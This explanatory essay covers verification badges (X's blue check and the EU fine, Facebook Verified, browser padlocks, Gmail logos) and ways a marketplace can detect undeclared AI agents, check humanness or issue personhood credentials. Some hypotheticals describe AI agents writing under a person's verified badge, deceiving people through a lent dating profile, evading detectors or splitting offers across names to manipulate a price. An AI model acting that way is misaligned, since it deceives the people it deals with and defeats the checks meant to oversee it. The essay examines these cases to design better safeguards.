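A marketplace can test a new label on volunteers before anyone relies on it. It has less control over what a check mark means, because its users have seen check marks on other sites for years. A seller who sees one beside "Maya R." will probably interpret it the way she learned to on those sites, whatever the marketplace checked.

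A verification badge can be accurate on its first day and mislead people later. This happens in four ways, even if nobody forges a badge:

- The issuer changes the criteria but keeps the symbol. For example, the marketplace checks passports for a year, then starts giving the same check mark to anyone who pays $8.
- One symbol covers several claims. A buyer who showed a passport and a buyer who confirmed a phone number get the same check mark.
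- Readers stretch a narrow claim into general trust. The marketplace confirms a buyer's face, and sellers conclude that he pays on time.
- Someone else takes over the account. Maya passes the check, then sells the account, loses it to a thief or lets an AI agent write for her.

### The blue check on Twitter and X

Twitter introduced its blue check in 2009, after impostors posed as celebrities. For the next 13 years, the company confirmed who ran an account before granting the badge. *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that an account had to be "active", "notable" and "authentic", and that proving authenticity could involve a photo of a driving licence. The badge therefore showed both that the account was genuine and that its owner was well known. This double meaning was already causing trouble in November 2017, when Twitter paused the programme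 because it confused people, according to X, as cited in the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) on the blue check.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and on 9 November the company began selling its blue check for $7.99 a month. Impostors with blue checks posed as Donald Trump, the basketball player LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly, and Twitter stopped the sales after two days. The fake Eli Lilly account announced that insulin was free and stayed up for about eight hours. The real company lost billions of dollars in market value, though Xiao and colleagues say it is hard to know how much the tweet contributed.

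Sales resumed on 12 December, but an account now had to be at least 90 days old, with a confirmed phone number and no recent changes to its profile. Until Twitter (now X) began removing the old checks in April 2023, a blue check could mean either that the company had confirmed the account holder's identity or that the holder was paying.

The most important change was that accounts no longer had to be "authentic", only "non-deceptive". An account under an invented name can avoid imitating anyone, even though it can't prove that it belongs to the person named. The Commission gives @EcomDonaldDuck as an example of a verified account with a fictitious name.

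X confirmed in September 2023 that it had added a voluntary ID check. Subscribers who pass it have the same blue checkmark as those who skip it. Readers can tell them apart only by opening a pop-up, which says "ID verified" instead of "verified".

### What people thought the check meant

Xiao and colleagues surveyed 300 US adults in January 2023, about two months after the sales began. The sample was representative of the population in gender, age and race, and they excluded one person who named Bill Clinton as the current president. In one of the survey's 37 questions, they listed nine criteria and asked which ones an account had to meet to get a verified badge.

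| Where the account is | People who chose "the platform confirms identity" | People who chose "a paid subscription" |
|---|---|---|
| Social media in general | 260 (87%) | 25 (8%) |
| Facebook | 224 (75%) | 28 (9%) |
| TikTok | 195 (65%) | 32 (11%) |
| Twitter | 154 (52%) | 170 (57%) |

The 154 people who chose identity for Twitter were wrong, because the company no longer required proof of identity. At least 25 people chose both answers, since the two Twitter figures add up to 324 and only 299 people answered. They knew that Twitter charged for the check and still believed that it confirmed who was paying. People who rated their digital knowledge highest made the mistake about as often (47%) as those who rated it lowest (48%).

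The survey can't show how many people misread the check today. Many blue checks in January 2023 still came from the old programme, so the belief was true of some accounts people saw. Readers have also had almost four years to learn about the change.

There is less evidence that people take a check mark as a sign of honesty. When Xiao and colleagues asked what a verified badge means in general, about 61% wrote that the account holder was who they claimed to be, and only 7% mentioned credibility or trustworthiness. Two 2019 studies they cite found that a blue check didn't make tweets significantly more believable. But judging a tweet is different from sending money to a stranger. The Commission describes a travel company's customer who complained on X about a missing refund and ended up dealing with a scammer whose fake company account had a blue check. People can lose money this way just by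 believing that the account belongs to the company, even if they don't take the blue check as a sign of honesty.

### The European Commission's decision

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Of this, €45 million was for the blue check. The rest was for X's poor archive of advertisements and for obstructing researchers' access to data. Article 25(1) of the Act forbids platforms to design their interfaces in ways that deceive users or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a notice from Poland's communications regulator, UKE, points out that the Act doesn't require platforms to verify anyone. X broke Article 25(1) by labelling accounts as verified without reliably verifying them.

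The Commission mainly argued that X had kept the look of the 2009 badge after removing the checks behind it. Other platforms still used similar marks for confirmed identities, which made people more likely to misread X's badge. X said that people reviewed every application, but the Commission calculated from X's staff numbers that a review took at most 53 to 79 seconds on average. X explained the check on a separate help page, three clicks from the timeline. It also showed subscribers' replies more prominently without telling readers that this was a paid benefit.

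X's own documents weakened its defence. X acknowledged in its risk assessment that some users might mistakenly think it had verified subscribers' identities. When the Commission asked, X said it had done no research on how people understood the checkmark.

X argued that the average user knew about the change from the news and X's own announcements. The Commission answered that most of this coverage was in English and had ended by early 2024, while X has more than 100 million users in the EU, which has 24 official languages. Germany's regulator had sided with X on this point in an early, cursory assessment, because the help pages were open to everyone and the media had often discussed the check. After investigating, the Commission decided that a help page so far from the badge couldn't correct the impression the badge gave.

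X also objected that the survey by Xiao and colleagues was small, American and carried out before the law applied to the company. The criticism is fair, since the Commission had not tested European users itself. The Commission replied that calling an unverified account "verified" is so plainly deceptive that no consumer test is necessary. This is convincing for the words "This account is verified", but less so for the symbol alone, because the meaning of a symbol depends on what readers currently believe.

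X also argued that the new policy aimed to reduce the number of fake accounts. The Commission replied that even if it did, the badge would still be deceptive, because it presented every holder as authentic when some were not. By the same reasoning, a marketplace may use a weak check, such as confirming a phone number, if its badge claims only that the number was confirmed.

From May to September 2025, X showed users in Europe a translated banner about the blue check. X said the banner received over 90 million unique impressions. The Commission judged this insufficient because each user saw the banner once, while the misleading design stayed in place. It told X to stop describing accounts as verified without reliably verifying them, explain the blue check more prominently, end the misleading promotion of subscribers' posts and publicise the changes. X had 60 working days to say how it would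 comply and 90 to comply.

*What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) recounts that a committee of the US House of Representatives made the text of the decision public in January 2026. The Commission published it months later, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that on 15 July 2026 the EU announced it had accepted measures X proposed to remedy its violations. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) adds that the plan concerns transparency and researchers' access to data, and that X has six months to carry it out.

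The plan probably doesn't settle the dispute over the blue check, because the decision required an action plan only for the other two violations. Two weeks after the announcement, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) wrote in *Renting credibility*, for the European consumer organisation BEUC, that the check's changed definition was causing confusion that scammers could exploit.

The decision may matter to smaller sites as well as X. Article 25(1) does not apply to practices that the EU's older law on unfair commercial practices already covers, so a check mark that misleads someone into a purchase might break that law instead.

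### Facebook's selfie badge and its paid badge

On 24 July 2026, Meta announced a free badge for ordinary Facebook users. Meta's *Introducing Facebook Verified* (2026) explains that the user records a short video selfie, which the company compares with the photos already on the profile. Users must be at least 18 and in good standing under Facebook's rules, especially those against fraud. Business Pages and accounts in professional mode aren't eligible. The badge appears on profiles and in Marketplace, Dating and Groups, and Meta plans to add it to posts in the main feed.

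Meta is more open than X about the limits of its badge. It states that the badge doesn't mean Facebook endorses a user or guarantees that the user is trustworthy. But Meta also makes two claims about what the badge does mean, and they are easy to confuse. It says that a profile "belongs to a real person", and that readers can know "there's a real person on the other end" before they respond to a listing. A selfie is decent evidence that a real person had the profile on the day of the check, but it can't show who is using the profile later.

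The video selfie doesn't confirm a name either, because Meta compares it with the account's own photos, not with an identity document or an outside database (PPC Land, 2026). A scammer could open a profile under any name, upload photos of her own face and pass the check. Years of photos would be better evidence than three from last week, but the badge doesn't show which the account had. Meta hadn't published how close a match it requires, how often the check fails or how long it keeps the videos.

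The announcement came while Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, was deciding how large platforms should check users' identities. The UK's Online Safety Act requires the largest platforms to offer users a way to verify their identity, and to let adults filter out users who haven't done so. Ofcom listed Facebook among these platforms on 10 July and consulted on draft guidance from then until 2 October. In *Meta's new "Facebook Verified" badge*, Babbs and Stewardson (2026) used the badge to test the draft. They write for Clean Up the Internet, a British group that campaigns for user verification.

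Babbs and Stewardson list several weaknesses in the badge. Meta doesn't explain how it would detect a synthetic face or whether one face can verify many accounts. It also doesn't mention repeating the check, either periodically or when the account changes. Their main objection is that the badge's stated purpose is vague, which matters because different purposes need different checks. To stop one person from running 100 profiles, Meta would have to limit how many accounts one face can verify. To stop impersonation, it would need evidence from outside the profile.

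Babbs and Stewardson conclude that Facebook Verified would nevertheless satisfy much of Ofcom's draft guidance. Ofcom would measure a scheme largely against the platform's own purpose, and a vague purpose is easy to meet. It encourages platforms to document how they applied the guidance but doesn't require it, and it asks them to check more than one attribute only "in most cases". They think the badge is most likely to fail on reliability, where the draft is most detailed. It isn't clear that Meta meant the badge to satisfy the Act, but their criticism of the draft applies to any platform that writes its own goals.

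Meta also sells a badge, and its history resembles that of X's check. In January 2023, Facebook still reserved its check for notable people and organisations. A month later, Meta announced a $12 subscription that included a badge for accounts it had authenticated with a government ID (MacRumors, *Facebook Announces $12/Month 'Meta Verified' Subscription Service*, 2023). The blue check is now also part of Meta One, a subscription in limited testing. Meta says it will try to verify these subscribers automatically from their activity across its platforms. It may still use documents, since it can remove the badge if a profile no longer matches what the subscriber uploaded. But a reader can't tell from the blue check whether Meta verified its owner from an ID or only from activity.

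According to PPC Land, the paid badge indicates that an account belongs to a named business or public figure, while the free one indicates that a human completed a face check. A company can qualify for the paid badge but can't complete a face check, and a person who passes the face check may be using a false name. Meta uses the word "verified" for both badges, so readers have to know the difference already.

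### What the seller learns if Maya passed the selfie check

Suppose the bicycle marketplace adopts a check like Facebook's. Maya passes it in August, and a badge appears beside her name. In December she connects Errand Co.'s agent, which offers the seller $180.

| What the seller might conclude | Does the badge support it? |
|---|---|
| In August, someone's face matched the photos on this profile. | Yes |
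| Her name is Maya. | No, because the marketplace didn't check the name. |
| She still controls the account. | Weakly, because she could have sold or lost it since August. |
| She is writing these messages. | No, the agent is writing them. |
| She has agreed to pay $180. | No, this would take a signed grant from her. |
| She will turn up with the money. | No, her 40 purchases without a dispute are better evidence. |

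The badge still makes it more likely that a real person is responsible for the account, and if the marketplace allows one account per face, a swindler can't easily collect 100 badges. But it also makes the seller more likely to misjudge who is writing, because it gives her a reason not to suspect a machine when she otherwise might have.

If the seller is in the EU, the agent also has to disclose that it is an AI. She would then see a badge for a real person and an AI disclosure on the same offer. She might reasonably but wrongly conclude that Maya writes the messages with some help from software.

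Agents may also write a large share of the messages that carry the badge. Suppose 10,000 accounts have it. The owners of 500 let agents send 100 messages a day from each account, and the other 9,500 owners each send five a day themselves. Agents then write 50,000 of the 97,500 badged messages sent each day, or about 51%.

messages from agents = 500 × 100 = 50,000

messages from people = 9,500 × 5 = 47,500

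share of badged messages from agents = 50,000 ÷ 97,500 ≈ 51%

The badge correctly indicates that each of the 10,000 accounts belongs to a real person, but agents write just over half of the messages that appear beside it.

Issuers have mostly treated a change in who controls an account as a security problem. Xiao and colleagues note that account verification isn't meant to protect against a stolen account, just as a genuine website certificate doesn't stop someone from breaking into the site. Connecting an agent is harder to notice than theft, because the owner does it willingly and keeps the same name and photo. Meta may remove the paid badge when a name changes, and X reviews subscribers' accounts again after profile changes, but neither rule would catch Maya's agent.

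### The padlock, company names and email logos

Browsers and email services had similar problems with their security signs. From the 1990s, browsers showed a padlock when the connection was encrypted and the site had a valid certificate for its domain name. Many people thought the padlock meant the site was safe. Xiao and colleagues cite research showing that users confuse encryption with authentication, taking a private connection as proof of who is at the other end.

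The padlock became less informative mainly because more sites had it. When certificates cost money and took effort to get, mostly banks and shops had them. Free certificates became common in the 2010s, and scammers used them too. Google's Chrome team reported in 2023 that nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used encryption and therefore displayed the padlock. In the team's 2021 study, only 11% of participants understood precisely what the padlock meant. Chrome replaced it in September 2023 with a neutral icon of two sliders.

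Extended-validation certificates were meant to give people better information. The certificate authority checked that a company legally existed, and browsers displayed its name beside the web address, often in green. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and got a certificate for it. Some browsers showed the same name for his site as for the payments company Stripe, which is registered in Delaware. The certificate was accurate, but company names aren't unique. Google's researchers found that people's behaviour hardly changed when Chrome stopped showing the names. Chrome and Firefox moved them to a details panel in autumn 2019.

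Email has had some of the same problems. Brand Indicators for Message Identification (BIMI) lets a company display its logo beside messages that pass DMARC, the check that the visible domain is genuine. Since May 2023, Gmail has added a blue check mark if a certificate authority has also confirmed the company's right to the logo as a registered trademark. Within weeks, the security engineer Chris Plummer found a scam email with UPS's logo and the check mark. Google first dismissed his report, then accepted it and began requiring a DKIM signature, because messages had been able to get the check mark by passing a weaker test.

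Gmail was more careful when it later accepted a cheaper certificate for logos that aren't registered trademarks. It shows those logos without the check mark, so the mark keeps its original meaning. However, the check mark applies to a domain rather than to the writer of an email, so if the bicycle shop earned one, it would also appear on the emails its AI agent sends overnight.

### Rules for a badge that keeps its meaning

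The marketplace should use each symbol for only one claim. A matched face and a confirmed phone number need different marks, and a paid subscription needs one that doesn't look like a check mark. Xiao and colleagues mention that the code-sharing site GitHub and the messaging app Signal use symbols other than a check mark for people who support projects financially.

A single tap on the badge should show the claim, the issuer and the date. It should also list the things that people are most likely to assume wrongly, which the marketplace can learn from its tests. The text for Maya's badge might be:

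```
Face matched to profile photos
Checked by:    market.example
Checked on:    14 August 2026
Not checked:   name, ability to pay, who writes the messages
```

If the marketplace changes the criteria, it should introduce a new symbol and remove the old one from every account. Letting existing holders keep the old symbol while new ones qualify under the new criteria would recreate the confusion on Twitter in early 2023. Minor changes, such as better software for comparing faces, don't need a new symbol as long as the text behind the badge is still true of everyone who has it.

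The marketplace should ask for a fresh check when control of an account may have changed, such as after a password reset, or after a new phone is followed by new bank details. It should hide the badge until the owner passes again. This would stop a stranger who had bought Maya's account, but it wouldn't help with her agent. She could record another selfie in a minute, and the agent would go on writing. Even a liveness check confirms only that a living person is in front of the camera at that moment.

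A human badge should therefore never appear on a message that an agent sent. It can stay on Maya's profile, worded as a claim about the account's owner. The agent's messages should carry the label "AI agent acting for Maya R." instead of the badge. If the marketplace can't reliably tell the agent's messages from Maya's, it should show the badge only on profiles.

### Do more symbols cause more confusion?

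A separate symbol for every claim could leave the seller with a row of icons she doesn't understand. Twitter's experience supports this objection. When it began selling blue checks, it also introduced gold ones for businesses and grey ones for governments. In the survey by Xiao and colleagues, 80% of people didn't know what a gold check meant and 9% got it right. For grey checks, the figures were 87% and 5%. Grey also has a different meaning on Reddit, which PPC Land reports began testing grey checks in December 2025 for public figures, experts and trusted partners.

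The gold and grey checks were only weeks old at the time of the survey, so people would probably understand them better now. Misunderstanding a symbol is also more dangerous than not recognising it, because a seller who thinks she already knows what a blue check means has no reason to tap it and find out. Only about one person in ten gave a wrong meaning for the gold check, while 52% were wrong about the familiar blue one, though this comparison is rough because the questions took different forms.

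The objection is still a good reason to limit what appears on a phone screen. The marketplace can keep the claims separate in its records and show, in words, the one that matters for the seller's next decision. When the offer arrives, she needs to see "AI agent acting for Maya R." When she is about to accept, "Maya has authorised this price" is more useful, provided the marketplace has checked the authorisation. Before she gives out her address, she could see how many purchases the account has completed. Words take more space than icons and need translating, but with them the seller doesn't have to guess whether a check mark means the same thing as it does on another site.

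## Handling agents that carry no label

If the offer from "Maya R." arrives with no label, signature or grant, it may come from a person, or from an AI agent whose operator hasn't declared it. The marketplace can look for signs of automation, ask the account's owner to prove that she is human, or set a test that only an AI agent should pass. These checks are meant to establish whether the buyer is a person or an AI agent, and they don't show whether the buyer is honest.

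The marketplace can also limit every unlabelled account to, say, ten opening offers an hour, without deciding which accounts are agents or accusing anyone. Few people would notice the limit, and it slows down fast agents. It does not stop a swindler who needs only one victim a day.

### What gives an agent away

Request headers and the way a program opens its encrypted connection give a website clues about the visitor's software. A script on the page can read the window size and record clicks, scrolling and pointer movements. A detector is a program that learns from visits of known origin, then uses such signals to estimate who or what is behind a new one.

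*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) tested whether detectors can tell people, older bots and AI agents apart. Twelve people, three AI agents and six bots that followed fixed rules did the same tasks in a mock online shop, such as adding a USB drive costing at most $22 to the cart. The shop recorded 720 visits.

| Median for one visit | People | Rule-following bots | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
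| Time from first to last request | 39 seconds | 4 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Gap between requests | 0.6 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

The agents paused longest between requests, but Xu and Li consider timing unreliable because operators can easily change it. Software fingerprints didn't help much either, because bots and agents that used the same tools had identical ones, and some fingerprints matched that of an ordinary Chrome browser. Behaviour on the page was more informative. People generally moved the pointer and scrolled more, and their visits varied the most.

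Four detectors classified 600 test visits as coming from people, bots or agents, with an average accuracy of 95.8%. All four separated people from machines without error, but they sometimes confused bots with agents. The two least accurate detectors misclassified 46 and 47 of the 360 bot visits as agents.

The result for people rests on only 24 visits by four participants. Even if 24 different people had made those visits, a detector that wrongly flags 10% of people would have about an 8% chance of making no mistakes. To show that the error rate is below 1%, researchers would need to test about 300 people with no false flags.

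The experiment also didn't test the case that matters most to the bicycle seller, an AI agent trying to pass for a person. One bot imitated a person and two imitated agents, but the agents didn't disguise themselves, and the detectors had trained on visits by the same three agents. A swindler's agent would be harder to catch, and so would an agent working in Maya's own browser, where her pointer movements may be mixed with its clicks.

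### Why half the flagged accounts can belong to people

In the earlier example of a platform with 1,000,000 accounts, labels covered 40,000 of the 50,000 agents, which left 10,000 agents and 950,000 people without labels. Suppose a detector catches 90% of those agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people.

flagged agents = 0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000

flagged people = 0.01 × 950,000 = 9,500

share of people among flagged accounts = 9,500 ÷ 18,500 ≈ 51%

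The detector classifies 99% of people correctly, but just over half of the accounts it flags belong to people. Successful labelling raises that share, because the 40,000 agents that declared themselves are no longer there for the detector to catch. To bring the share below 10%, the platform would have to reduce false flags to about 0.1% of people, or 950.

Most of the flagged agents' owners may have done little wrong. If 5,000 of the 10,000 unlabelled agents are fraudulent and the detector catches 90% of both fraudulent and honest agents, a ban on every flagged account would remove 4,500 fraudulent agents, 4,500 honest ones and 9,500 people wrongly flagged as agents. Labelling all of these accounts "AI agent" would be milder, but the label would be false for the 9,500 people, who make up just over half of them.

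A flag is therefore a reason to ask a question, and the penalty should depend on what else the marketplace knows:

| What the marketplace knows | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| A detector flagged the account. | Lower its hourly limit on offers, and ask the owner to declare an agent or pass a human check. |
| The owner hasn't answered after a week. | Keep the limit and send a reminder. Silence doesn't prove automation. |
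| The owner declares an agent. | Label the agent's messages and restore the normal limit. |
| There is separate evidence of fraud, such as several confirmed complaints. | Suspend the account, whether a person or an agent runs it, and let the owner appeal to a human reviewer. |

Appeals take a lot of reviewers' time at this scale. If all 9,500 people appealed and each case took ten minutes, reviewers would need almost 1,600 hours, or about 40 working weeks. Leaving out human review is worse for the people affected. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes a woman who lost her Instagram account after a false flag. She sent in videos of herself, but they didn't help, and she found no person to appeal to.

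Mistakes will also affect some people more than others. A blind seller who uses a keyboard and a screen reader may never move a pointer, so she could be mistaken for an agent. On Reddit, a volunteer moderator who runs a small script from her own account can look automated even if she types every comment. Steve Huffman, the company's chief executive, has acknowledged this grey area. Reddit also counts users' accusations as a signal, and PPC Land points out that people could accuse accounts whose opinions they dislike to trigger checks on them.

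### How Reddit and X ask for proof of a person

Reddit puts an [App] label on permitted bots. In March 2026 it announced that it would ask some accounts without that label to confirm that a human is behind them. It makes the request when an account behaves suspiciously, for example in how fast it posts, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. Reddit expects these requests to be rare and may restrict accounts that fail the check.

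Reddit started with checks on the user's own device, such as passkeys and Apple's Face ID, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. These checks are quick and don't reveal the user's name. But Reddit concedes that a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something". It doesn't show that each account belongs to a different person, so one person with a phone could confirm 100 accounts.

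To address that, Reddit was considering outside providers such as World ID, which uses a biometric scan to establish that someone is a distinct person. Reddit would learn the result but not the person's identity. Reddit uses government ID only where the law requires it, naming the UK and Australia, and calls that method the least secure and least private.

In October 2026, X introduced a similar check for accounts with "unusual or automated-looking activity" (X's announcement, quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness*, 2026). The owner has to send a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, and X also plans to accept a wave of the hand in front of the camera (Hutchinson, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, 2026). Google asks some users for a selfie video before it unlocks certain features, to check that a bot didn't create or use the account for abuse (Google's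 *Take, manage & use a selfie video*).

X calls this a liveness check. *Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) defines the technique as deciding whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person physically present at the sensor rather than, for instance, to a photograph. AI-generated video makes that decision harder. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) urged standards bodies to reconsider how much to trust selfie checks without other evidence.

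### Why passing a check doesn't show who writes next

As with Facebook Verified, someone can pass a human check and leave the writing to an agent. If the marketplace flags Maya's account because her agent sent 60 messages in an hour, she can pass the check by looking into her phone's camera for three seconds, and the agent can then keep sending messages.

Reddit CEO Huffman says he wants to find out whether "there [is] actually a human using Reddit right now", whatever tools that human uses, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*. A check can answer that only for the moment it takes place. More frequent checks leave less time in between for an agent to use the account, but a check before every message would drive people away long before it discouraged a patient operator.

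Suppose that, among the 18,500 flagged accounts, 98% of the people pass the check and the owners of half the agents pass it on their agents' behalf. That would leave 190 people and 4,500 agents under suspicion, so people would make up only 4% of those remaining. The check would clear nearly everyone whom the detector wrongly flagged, but it would also clear 4,500 agents.

A human check is a good way to correct a detector's mistakes, but if Maya passes, the marketplace should only lift the restriction, not give her a "human" badge.

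### Personhood credentials

The checks on Reddit and X start from scratch on each site, and the simplest ones can't stop one person from passing for many accounts. A personhood credential would solve both problems. It would let someone prove to any website that she is a real person, without revealing which one. Adler and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and Oxford, set two requirements for such a system:

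- Each issuer gives a person at most one credential.
- Nobody can trace or link its use. Websites can't connect a person's accounts on different sites through the credential, even if they cooperate with each other and the issuer.

Maya would first enrol with an issuer, perhaps a government office. The evidence should depend on something that happened offline, such as an appointment or getting a passport, because an AI can't turn up in person. The issuer checks that she doesn't already have one of its credentials, then puts one on her phone. The credential should expire or require a fresh check from time to time, so that a thief or a buyer can't use it forever.

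When she joins the marketplace, her phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that she holds a valid credential without revealing it. To prevent a second registration, her phone can also compute a pseudonym from a secret in the credential and the name of the site:

pseudonym = F(secret, "market.example")

F is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Maya's credential always gives the same result at market.example, so the marketplace would notice if she tried to register again or return after a ban. The credential gives a different result at another site, and nobody without the secret can link the two results.

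A single issuer for everyone would be most effective against fake accounts, but it would have great power over who can take part online. If people could get unlimited credentials, the system wouldn't harm privacy, but it also wouldn't stop swindlers. Adler and colleagues propose a compromise with several issuers, each limited to one credential per person. If the marketplace accepts four issuers and allows one account per credential, a swindler can open four accounts with his own credentials. To open 100, he would need the credentials of at least 24 other people.

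A bot operator may be able to buy credentials. If people can secretly lend theirs, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people confirm accounts and then hand them over to bots. Human workers already solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, for a fraction of a cent each. Limits per credential make buying them more expensive, since the operator needs another person's credential after each ban. But the privacy rules prevent other sites from seeing that a marketplace has banned a credential, so the same person can rent it out again elsewhere.

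Exclusion is a more serious objection, because it affects people who have done nothing wrong. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees in particular may struggle to get or keep a credential. A hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents. A site that expects credentials might then treat everyone without one as a probable bot. Adler and colleagues suggest using credentials to unlock extra features, not basic access. The marketplace could, for example, set higher limits on offers for accounts with a credential and still let everyone else buy items.

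A few institutions would also gain power. An issuer could create false credentials for its own use or refuse to serve certain websites. Large platforms could decide which issuers to accept. They could also enforce bad rules more effectively, because a user banned by mistake could no longer open a new account. Audits and a choice of issuers reduce these risks, but that choice does little to help someone whose main platforms accept only one issuer. The credential alone would not make anyone anonymous, since websites could still track people through their browsers.

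### Lending the credential to an agent

The holder of a personhood credential can still let an agent write for them. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who hands a verified dating profile to an AI and has it deceive people. The credential limits him to one profile, or a few, which reduces the damage but does little to help the person he deceives. A site that bans such handovers would have to detect them by other means, for instance by noticing that an account is active at all hours.

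They also propose a more open use, in which an agent discloses that it is an agent and proves that it acts for a real person. Their hypothetical example is a marketplace, much like the one in the bicycle sale, where AI assistants negotiate for buyers who may not exist. If Maya's agent could show that it acts for a holder of a personhood credential, the seller would know that the buyer is real, and the marketplace could suspend Maya if she ignored complaints about her agent.

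The main benefit is that the marketplace can tell when several agents belong to the same person. Suppose a buyer who wants to pay less for the $200 bicycle has four agents offer $90, $95, $100 and $105 under different names, so that a fifth agent's offer of $120 looks generous. If all five agents have to present a pseudonym from his credential, the marketplace can tell that the offers come from one buyer and reject or merge them.

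Adler and colleagues expect that even if credentials are voluntary, agents without one will look suspicious. Honest people would have good reason to back their agents with a credential, so sellers would learto be wary of the rest. But this works only if honest people can easily get a credential. While many can't, or don't trust any of the issuers, a missing credential reflects a buyer's circumstances as much as her intentions.

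How Maya lends her credential also matters. If she copied its secret to Errand Co.'s servers, the agent could pass as a human on any website that accepts the credential. She should keep the secret on her phone and use it to approve a separate, limited statement, such as "A person with a valid credential authorises this agent on market.example until Friday." The marketplace has to treat this statement differently from proof that a person is present, and show the seller "AI agent, backed by a verified person", never just "verified person".

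Such a statement covers much less than the signed grant that Maya could give her agent, and it leaves out her name and price limit. If the agent causes a loss, the seller may want to sue and would need to know whom. Adler and colleagues accept that some situations require the identity of a specific principal, which the credential is designed to hide.

### Asking agents to prove that they are agents

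Some websites have the opposite problem of keeping people out. Examples include Moltbook, a social network for agents, and ClawTasks, where agents hire each other for cryptocurrency. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that these networks do not check that their users are agents. A person could join, pose as an agent and feed the others false information.

Several hobby projects had already built tests to identify AI agents that typically asked the visitor to compute a hash or decode a string. A person can't do that quickly by hand, but a ten-line script can, so passing shows only that the visitor is automated.

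*ACAPTCHA* tries to separate agents from both people and scripts. It defines an agent as something that can act, reason and remember within a time limit. A simple script can act and remember but can't reason, and a person can do all three but too slowly. The limit therefore has to be much longer than an AI needs and much shorter than a person needs.

The test is a short chain of web pages. One page might describe three couriers in ordinary prose and include an instruction to open the page of the one that delivers on Saturdays. The next might contain a question that depends on a price from the first. The server generates a new story each time, so a visitor can't reuse old answers. Xu, Li and colleagues tried the test on real agents but simulated people using models of human thinking, so how real people would do is still unknown, especially if they have software to help them.

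In *Proof-of-Agentness*, the paper that also tested detectors, Xu and Li have the more modest goal of getting evidence that a language model took part in an interaction. They want this evidence because an agent spends computing power on every step, while a script can flood a service with junk using very little. Their test gives the visitor a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words, full of irrelevant figures, and asks a question about it, such as which of two substances had the higher reading. The server fills in the report from a list of facts, so it has the answer without using a model itself.

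Eight small, fast language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, usually within a few seconds. They used an average of 1,647 tokens (the units of text models process) per question. One model lost two points because its safety filter blocked questions about food safety. Two simple scripts answered 4% and 21% of the questions correctly.

A success rate of 21% is too high if the site allows retries. With ten attempts, the better script would have about a 90% chance of getting through (1 − 0.79¹⁰). Requiring three correct answers in a row would reduce its chance to about 1% (0.21³), but about one agent in ten would then fail (1 − 0.965³). These figures assume every question is equally hard. Xu and Li suggest screening out questions that simple scripts can solve, which would block fewer honest agents.

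A person with an AI tool can pass either test. For Xu and Li's test, she can paste the report into a chatbot and copy the answer, or read the report carefully herself, since the test doesn't require machine speed. ACAPTCHA's time limit may prevent copying by hand, but she can have her agent take the test and then tell it exactly what to post. On Moltbook, her words would appear under the name of an agent that had passed the test itself, which is the reverse of what happened with Maya's selfie.

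A script's owner can use the same trick by paying for a model once to pass the test, then letting the script make the submissions. If one pass is good for 1,000 submissions, the test's 1,647 tokens come to fewer than two per submission, too few to deter anyone. Xu and Li recognise this and recommend limiting what each pass allows and how long it lasts. More frequent tests would keep scripts out more reliably, but honest agents would also have to use more tokens to pass them.

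Xu and Li also propose an "AgentScore" from 0 to 100 to help a site decide whom to admit. A visitor gets 100 by passing the test or by presenting a verified declaration, such as a Web Bot Auth signature. This undermines the score, because a signature identifies a key, which a script can use as easily as an agent can. Xu and Li make this point elsewhere in the paper. A site that wants to know whether a model took part should record the signature and the test result separately.

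The bicycle marketplace has little reason to set such a test for buyers. A swindler's agent would pass it, and an honest agent can declare itself without one. Hardly anyone would falsely claim to be an agent if the claim brings no privileges. The test could be useful on the marketplace's interface for agents if scripts start flooding it with junk offers. Passing should only let the offer into the queue, not add an "AI agent" label to the message, because the seller would take the label as a claim about who wrote it.
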